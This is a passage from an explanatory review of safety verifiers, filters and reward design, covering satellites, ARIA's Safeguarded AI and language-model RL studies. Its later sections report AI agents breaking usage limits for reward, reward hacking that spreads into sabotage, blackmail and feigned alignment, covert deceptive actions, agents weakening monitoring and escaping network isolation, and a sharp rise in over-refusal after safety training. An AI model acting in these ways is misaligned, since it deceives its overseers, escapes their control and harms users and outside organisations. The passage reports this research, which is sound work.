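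ASTM International first issued its standard F3269 for unmanned aircraft in 2017. The requirements fall mainly on the parts around the untrusted controller, which is called the "complex function" in the standard. The monitor, the switch and the recovery controller must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment demands. The complex function doesn't have to, because the architecture is meant to allow functions that can't. It may be a neural network or conventional software that is too complicated to verify. The architecture therefore works with or without safety terms in the reward.

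How often the recovery controller takes over still matters, because a drone that keeps turning back does not complete its mission. A performance-only reward discourages takeovers that interrupt the task, but only if the complex controller trains with the switch active. Even then, some of the docking agents in Hamilton and colleagues' ablation study became dependent on the switch.

### A learned controller in orbit

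Spacecraft engineers use a similar arrangement. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful in-orbit test of an AI-based attitude controller, which turns a satellite to point in a chosen direction. The team trained the controller entirely in simulation. In orbit, it turned InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite, by changing the speeds of three spinning wheels.

A separate module, the Safety Cage, follows a design from a European handbook on machine learning in space. It limits the speed and torque of the wheels and monitors the satellite's rotation. If the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis, the module switches the controller off, because faster rotation could strain the antennas and disrupt communication. The fallback is to do nothing, which is safe because InnoCube's solar panels supply enough power even while the satellite tumbles.

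The first controller flew on 30 October 2025. Its reward favoured pointing accurately and included a mild penalty for rotation, but its training had no limit of 20 degrees per second. The team expected that it might exceed the limit on large turns, so they trained it further with the cage's limits in the simulation and a new penalty in the reward. With $\omega_k$ as the rate of rotation about axis $k$, in degrees per second, the penalty at each step is

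$$5\sum_{k=1}^{3}\max\bigl(0,\ |\omega_k|-10\bigr)^2$$

This penalty subtracts 20 from the reward at 12 degrees per second about one axis and 500 at 20 degrees per second, while a step of perfect pointing earns at most 21. It starts at 10 degrees per second because the satellite's operators wanted a buffer below the shutdown limit. Unlike a violation or correction penalty, it applies to rotation that the verifier still allows.

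Because of the new penalty, Djebko and colleagues also had to penalise abrupt changes in the wheel commands, so that the agent would not exploit the reward by switching rapidly between extremes.

The Safety Cage never had to intervene in any of the flights. The penalty may have contributed, but the first controller flew without it and didn't trigger a shutdown either. The limits on wheel speed are a more likely explanation. If the satellite and its wheels start at rest, the fastest rotation a wheel can produce is

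$$\omega_{\max} = \frac{I_{\text{wheel}}}{I_{\text{satellite}}}\,\Omega_{\max}$$

where $\Omega_{\max}$ is the highest permitted wheel speed and each $I$ is a moment of inertia, which measures resistance to a change in rotation. The published values give the following results.

| Axis | Wheel limit, first flight | Fastest rotation | Later wheel limit | Fastest rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 1,000 rpm | 8°/s | 1,500 rpm | 12°/s |
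| Pitch | 1,000 rpm | 8°/s | 1,500 rpm | 12°/s |
| Roll | 500 rpm | 17°/s | 700 rpm | 24°/s |

No command could have pushed the satellite from rest past 20 degrees per second under the first set of limits, and under the later set it could have exceeded that rate only about the roll axis. The satellite was already turning slowly when some of the tests began, so it could conceivably have reached the shutdown limit. But a controller with no safety term might also have flown without a shutdown.

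In December 2025, the retrained controller made seven attempts at one series of turns and six at another, and settled within 1 degree of the target every time. The satellite's conventional controller did so on three of the seven and two of the six. This is weak evidence of the learned controller's advantage, because the conventional one was designed for a mission that needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees. The flights also provide no evidence about the penalty, since none isolated its effect.

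The cooling and satellite teams both published after successful trials. A company whose agent overheated a building, or whose filter intervened so often that the agent was useless, would have less reason to publish. Published deployments can therefore show that a design is workable, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it fails.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The most ambitious plan for AI systems built around a verifier came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Its £59 million programme aimed to let powerful AI manage systems such as electricity grids with mathematical guarantees of safety. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original thesis, which centred on a "gatekeeper" that keeps an AI agent within agreed limits.

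Human experts first use AI to help build a mathematical model of the part of the world that the agent will affect, and they write a specification of what counts as safe. One possible specification is an upper limit on the probability that the agent injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Another AI then searches for a proof that the agent meets the specification. A much simpler program checks the proof, so people can rely on it without trusting the AI that found it.

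Dalrymple does not name a reward function. The passage on training says that policies should perform well in typical situations and have safety guarantees for their particular field of use. These guarantees are "finite-horizon", meaning they cover a limited period. The plan also includes a backup policy, which takes over when the verifier can't confirm that the main policy is safe. The backup performs somewhat worse, but its guarantees hold in more situations.

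This describes the finished system and leaves open how to train it. Dalrymple suggests several training methods, with different implications for the reward. One is to use a shield during training so that the agent chooses only among actions the verifier would accept. This works with a performance-only reward. Another is to collect cases in which the policy breaks the specification and add them to the training data. This can teach the agent to avoid such cases only if the training objective gives them low scores, so the objective needs a safety term or a task reward that the failure already lowers.

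The form of verification also matters. A verifier that checks each action while the system runs can work with a policy that proposes unsafe actions. If engineers instead want to prove in advance that a neural network is safe, training has to produce one that is safe without correction. Dalrymple allows for both approaches and also proposes training networks to be easier to verify.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), an April call for proposals, kept nearly the same aim. ARIA asked for a policy trained "to achieve task performance together with finite-horizon safety guarantees", and a verifier that could reject any action whose estimated risk was above a threshold. It planned to give £18 million to a single organisation for this and the other machine learning work. Applicants had to propose their own research directions, so they would have chosen the reward.

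ARIA never made the award. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the capabilities the money was meant to develop. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no applicant.

Nora Ammann, who had replaced Dalrymple as director, published version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It removes the machine learning area, moves that area's £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann's second reason for the change is that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely.

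Version 2.0 does not discuss the reward and has no equivalent of the earlier passage on training policies. Its closest passage describes a possible future control system with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The safety guarantee would apply to the three together, as in run-time assurance, so the main controller would not have to be safe by itself. A performance-only reward would fit this design, but Ammann does not recommend one.

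ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first-round projects were to run to completion. The original plan included a test of whether a verified controller could outperform unverified ones in simulation, but it would not necessarily have compared different rewards behind the same verifier.

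The change of direction also changes the verifier's role. In the new plan, AI systems mainly write software and proofs, and the verifier checks the finished work instead of each action. Dalrymple suggested in the interview that AI companies could use the same tools to train their models, with the verifier providing feedback on whether a proof is correct. He expects this feedback to be much harder to exploit than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. However, a proof only establishes what its specification states, so a model that earns its reward by passing the verifier gets no reward for avoiding harm that the specification leaves out.

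## Language models with task rewards and imperfect checks

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The state is the text so far, and an action is the next piece of text or a call to a tool, such as a web search or a computer command. The verifiers are mostly classifiers, rules and permissions. A classifier is a second model that estimates whether a request or an answer is harmful. A rule might forbid sending a password to a website, and a permission might let an agent read a folder but not change it.

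Language models lack the perfect filter that the theorem assumes, because nobody has a formal specification of harm in general. The designers of the hot-water tank's shield could list every unsafe water level, but no such list exists for text. The same paragraph about a poison can help a doctor or a murderer, and the damage happens in the outside world, which the verifier can't simulate. A classifier relies on the wording, so it lets some harmful answers through and blocks some harmless ones.

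Some narrow constraints are easier to enforce. If an agent may send at most ten requests to a paid service, software can count them and block the eleventh. This check is practically perfect, so the argument for a performance-only reward applies almost unchanged to that constraint. But most agents work under a mix of constraints, and software can check only some of them exactly.

### Checking answers and checking conduct

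In research on language models, a "verifier" is often a program that checks answers rather than one that enforces constraints. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), this program checks whether the model's final answer is correct and usually gives a reward of 1 or 0. This is a performance-only reward because it doesn't measure how the model behaved along the way. A coding agent could delete someone's files and still receive full reward if its code passed every test.

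*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of check in one training run. For mathematics, a program compares the model's answer with the known solution, and for code, it runs the code the model wrote. For safety, another language model, GPT-4o, grades the response using written guidance on what a good response to that prompt should contain. The paper calls all these rewards verifiable, but only the mathematics and code rewards rest on an objective test.

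The safety verifier in *Self-ReSET* (2026) labels each finished response as safe or unsafe, and as a refusal or an answer. The model earns a reward of 1 only if the response is both safe and suitably helpful for that prompt. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes training with rewards of this kind as a common second step, after supervised training on safe examples. Such a verifier scores finished responses without blocking any, so it supplies a safety term in the reward rather than a filter.

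### When task rewards leave safety intact

Companies often take a model that already refuses harmful requests and train it further for a particular task. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, can weaken those refusals even when all the examples are harmless. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon's cloud division and Duke University, investigates whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the same effect.

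RLVR maximises the share of correct answers minus a charge for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{correct}] - \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\eta$ sets the size of the charge. Suppose the model can respond to a prompt along several paths, and path $r$ is correct with probability $g(r)$ and safe with probability $s(r)$. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each path by a weight $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\eta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Cho and colleagues prove that the probability of a safe response then changes by at most

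$$\frac{\lvert \mathrm{Cov}(s, w)\rvert}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's paths. If safe and unsafe paths succeed equally often, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

For example, suppose an agent has one safe and one unsafe way of doing a task and starts by choosing each half the time. If both always succeed, training doesn't change these proportions. If the safe way succeeds only half the time, the unsafe way always succeeds, and $\eta$ is 0.25, the best policy chooses the unsafe way 88% of the time.

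The proof gives a reason why safety might survive RLVR, but it does not guarantee this. A mathematics reward is zero for any response to a harmful request, whether the model complies or refuses, so the covariance is zero on those prompts. But the proof assumes that the response to each prompt is optimised separately, while a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. The objective also covers only the training prompts, so if these contain no harmful requests, the penalty for moving away from the starting model does not directly protect its refusals.

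The researchers then tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 32 billion parameters before and after training on mathematics or code. They used five sets of harmful prompts and two automatic judges. Averaged over all comparisons, RLVR lowered the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by about 25 points. The table gives the share of harmful answers for the 32-billion-parameter models.

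| Prompts | Starting model | RLVR | Supervised: OpenThinker | Supervised: s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, varied harms (1,000) | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% | 50.3% |
| Hate speech (178) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 20.2% |
| Controversial topics (40) | 5.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| Physical safety (100) | 16% | 14% | 35% | 29% |
| Harmful questions (100) | 10% | 12% | 33% | 45% |

Although the average improved, the RLVR model did worse on the largest set of prompts, where its rate of harmful answers rose by nearly four standard errors. The BeaverTails rate rose in four of the six RLVR models, though three of those rises were small enough to be chance. It fell in the other two, which both started from a mathematics model that gave harmful answers to 63% of the prompts. Much of the average improvement therefore comes from models that were often unsafe before RLVR.

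The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also uneven, because the supervised models improved far more. Cho and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 13.3% to 16.7% with RLVR, but to 60.0% and 53.3% in the two supervised versions. A model that has barely changed in training should keep refusing harmful requests. However, one smaller model improved from 64.6% to 78.2% on a standard mathematics test with RLVR, while its BeaverTails rate rose only from 26.1% to 28.2%.

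Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, compared RLVR and supervised fine-tuning more fairly by using the same mathematics and coding tasks for both. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The average change was 1.53 percentage points with RLVR and 4.96 points with supervised fine-tuning. In a statistical test of equivalence, 47 of the 60 combinations of model and measure stayed within five points of the starting model under RLVR, compared with 32 under supervised fine-tuning. About half of the changes from supervised fine-tuning were improvements, so a smaller change means behaviour is more stable, but not necessarily safer.

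Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model also made supervised fine-tuning more stable. On two of the models, the strongest penalty cut the average change from 4.68 to 2.29 points. The penalty contains no definition of harm, so it preserves whatever the starting model does, including its faults.

The models in Elcock and colleagues' study had all already been through alignment training. The results therefore support leaving safety terms out of a later stage of training when the task doesn't reward misbehavior. They don't show that a model could become safe if no stage of its training included safety terms.

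### The safety tax

The case for leaving safety terms out would be stronger if including them made models less capable. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss of capability in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The study fine-tuned s1.1-32B, one of the two supervised models in the table above, on 1,000 examples of responses to harmful requests, using two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each request with a short fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of thought.

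| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

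The experiment's design probably exaggerates how much safety training harms reasoning. The last stage of training contained no reasoning problems, and the DirectRefusal examples trained the model to end its reasoning after a few words. The experiment also used supervised examples, so it did not test a safety term added to a reward for correct answers.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that much of the accuracy lost in safety training comes from imitating another author's style. They had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. With the original DirectRefusal examples, the accuracy of a smaller s1.1 model fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rewritten examples it fell only to 48.7%, though the average safety score was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. Rewriting helped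 much less with a third dataset, STAR-1, where accuracy after training was 44.1% with the rewritten examples and 40.7% with the originals.

Sun and colleagues reduced the tax further by training on safety and reasoning problems together. They also projected conflicting gradients, as Gu and colleagues do for robots, but altered only the safety gradient. On a 14-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 65.8 to 94.3, and the average score for mathematics, coding and knowledge from 73.4 to 73.8. The projection may have contributed little to this. When they left it out on a 7-billion-parameter model, the score on 500 mathematics problems fell from 93.1% to 90.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

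The drawback reappeared as unnecessary refusals. The smaller model originally refused 4.7% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. After safety training it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% if the training included harmless examples that it should answer. Reasoning benchmarks don't measure these refusals because they contain no requests that sound dangerous. For users, a model that refuses too much is like a robot with an over-cautious filter, but engineers can't fix the model by adjusting a filter.

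In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training models to refuse, using three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. No method achieved all three of the results they wanted: refusals that don't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that engineers can correct with small edits.

### When breaking a rule pays

Helping someone make a weapon doesn't raise a model's reward on a mathematics problem, but an agent that does practical work can often get more done by ignoring a limit. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks with this conflict and trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on them, with and without a violation penalty.

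In one task, the agent completes computing jobs on a local machine and can send some work to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of outside requests, but the tools allow more. Shen kept only tasks that the agent could complete within the rules and in which some violation earned more than any permitted strategy. The penalty subtracts 1 from the reward if the agent breaks a rule at any point, even if it later repairs the result. As in the three-action example, the penalty has to exceed the extra reward from breaking the rules.

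The table gives the results for 48 attempts in each condition. A work score of 1 means the agent completed all the work. A profitable violation is one that earned more than any permitted strategy could.

| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation, strict limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Profitable violation, strict limit | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
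| Work done, strict limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, generous limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Task training made the agent better at its job and much more likely to break the rules. Under the strict limit, the agent did much of the extra work with requests it had no permission to make, so its high score there is not a fair measure of how much the penalty lowered performance. Under the generous limit, the penalty lowered the score by only 0.034. There were no profitable violations in 48 attempts, but the true rate could still be about 6%.

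Removing most of the tasks in which a violation increased the reward from the training data only delayed the problem. When a quarter of the tasks were of this kind, the agent committed a violation in 18.8% of attempts, compared with 81.3% after equally long training in which all of them were. More training on the mixed data raised the rate to 97.9%. Adding the penalty after the agent had learned to break the rules only partly reversed the behavior.

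No filter blocked anything in these experiments. Software had to count the outside requests to calculate the penalty, so it could have blocked the excess ones instead, and a performance-only reward might then have been enough. A penalty is better justified when the designers of a training task know which actions break the rules but no verifier can identify those actions once the agent is deployed.

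Whether the penalty helps in such cases depends on how well the training generalizes. Shen tested the agents on 32 new tasks in which the rules about evidence changed while the agent was working. Both agents did all the work, but the one trained with the penalty did it without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the one trained on the task reward alone. In a harder test, where getting an approval created new obligations, the figures were 62.5% and 27.1%. The agent trained with the penalty still broke a rule in more than a third of its attempts at the harder test, so it needs other checks. Shen also notes that stronger models might start out safer, and the experiment did not test whether task rewards change them as much.

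### Reward hacking that spreads

Shen's agent earned its extra reward by doing real work. In reward hacking, an agent instead exploits a flaw in the check to get a high score without doing the task. For example, a programming agent might end the program before any test runs, so the testing software records no failures.

In a study published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models in coding environments whose checks the models could fool. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to fool the checks went on to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to accept their training.

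The most reliable remedy in that study was inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that describes hacking as acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but its misconduct is largely limited to the coding tasks, plausibly because the instruction keeps the model from associating hacking with behaving badly in general.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, a publicly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail, and included hints about how to cheat. They then put the model in invented situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to detect misaligned AI. In another, it was a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law.

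Misconduct rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. Repairing the tests prevented the rise, as did inoculation prompting. The researchers also tried training the model, before reinforcement learning, on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as useful and acceptable, but this backfired. The model then spoke favourably of hacking when questioned, but after it learned to hack, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had not seen the documents.

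The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit on the models they tested. Repairing the tests is safer when engineers can find the flaws. It also fits the earlier argument for improving the verifier, although the verifier here checks answers rather than conduct.

Neither remedy is a safety term, and Jose and Stastny did not train a model with a penalty for hacking, so their results don't show whether a penalty would have stopped the misconduct from spreading. The results do weaken the case for relying on a task reward and a separate filter. Unlike a robot, which exploits only the gap it finds in its filter, a language model that finds a gap in its tests may start to misbehave elsewhere, so the filter would have to recognise blackmail and false accusations as well as bad code.

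### Safety training alongside separate safeguards

OpenAI uses safety training and separate safeguards together. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a joint project with the evaluation group Apollo Research, the company trained two models to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. In tests, the rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task, fell from 13% to 0.4% for one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the other.

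If training reduces covert actions without making the remaining ones harder to detect, a monitor has fewer to miss. The same is true of unsafe proposals and an imperfect verifier. OpenAI reports that rare but serious failures remained, and that the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested.

Penalising what a monitor flags can also teach a model to avoid being flagged rather than to behave well. The monitor itself needs protection from the agents it watches. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened the company's monitoring during routine coding work (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*).

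Safety training has gaps too. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models by researchers at Huawei, warns that later training can systematically weaken a model's safety. It also found risks in commercial services that let users write the start of the model's answer, and calls for safeguards in those services. A company can close this second gap by changing what users may type, without retraining the model.

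In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally got round their network isolation and reached the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes alignment work in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, as well as tighter network controls, confined execution and monitoring of the agents' chains of thought. According to the report, the safeguards in OpenAI's public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This implies that those safeguards were not protecting the test, so preventing the breach depended on the agents' training and the network isolation, and both failed.
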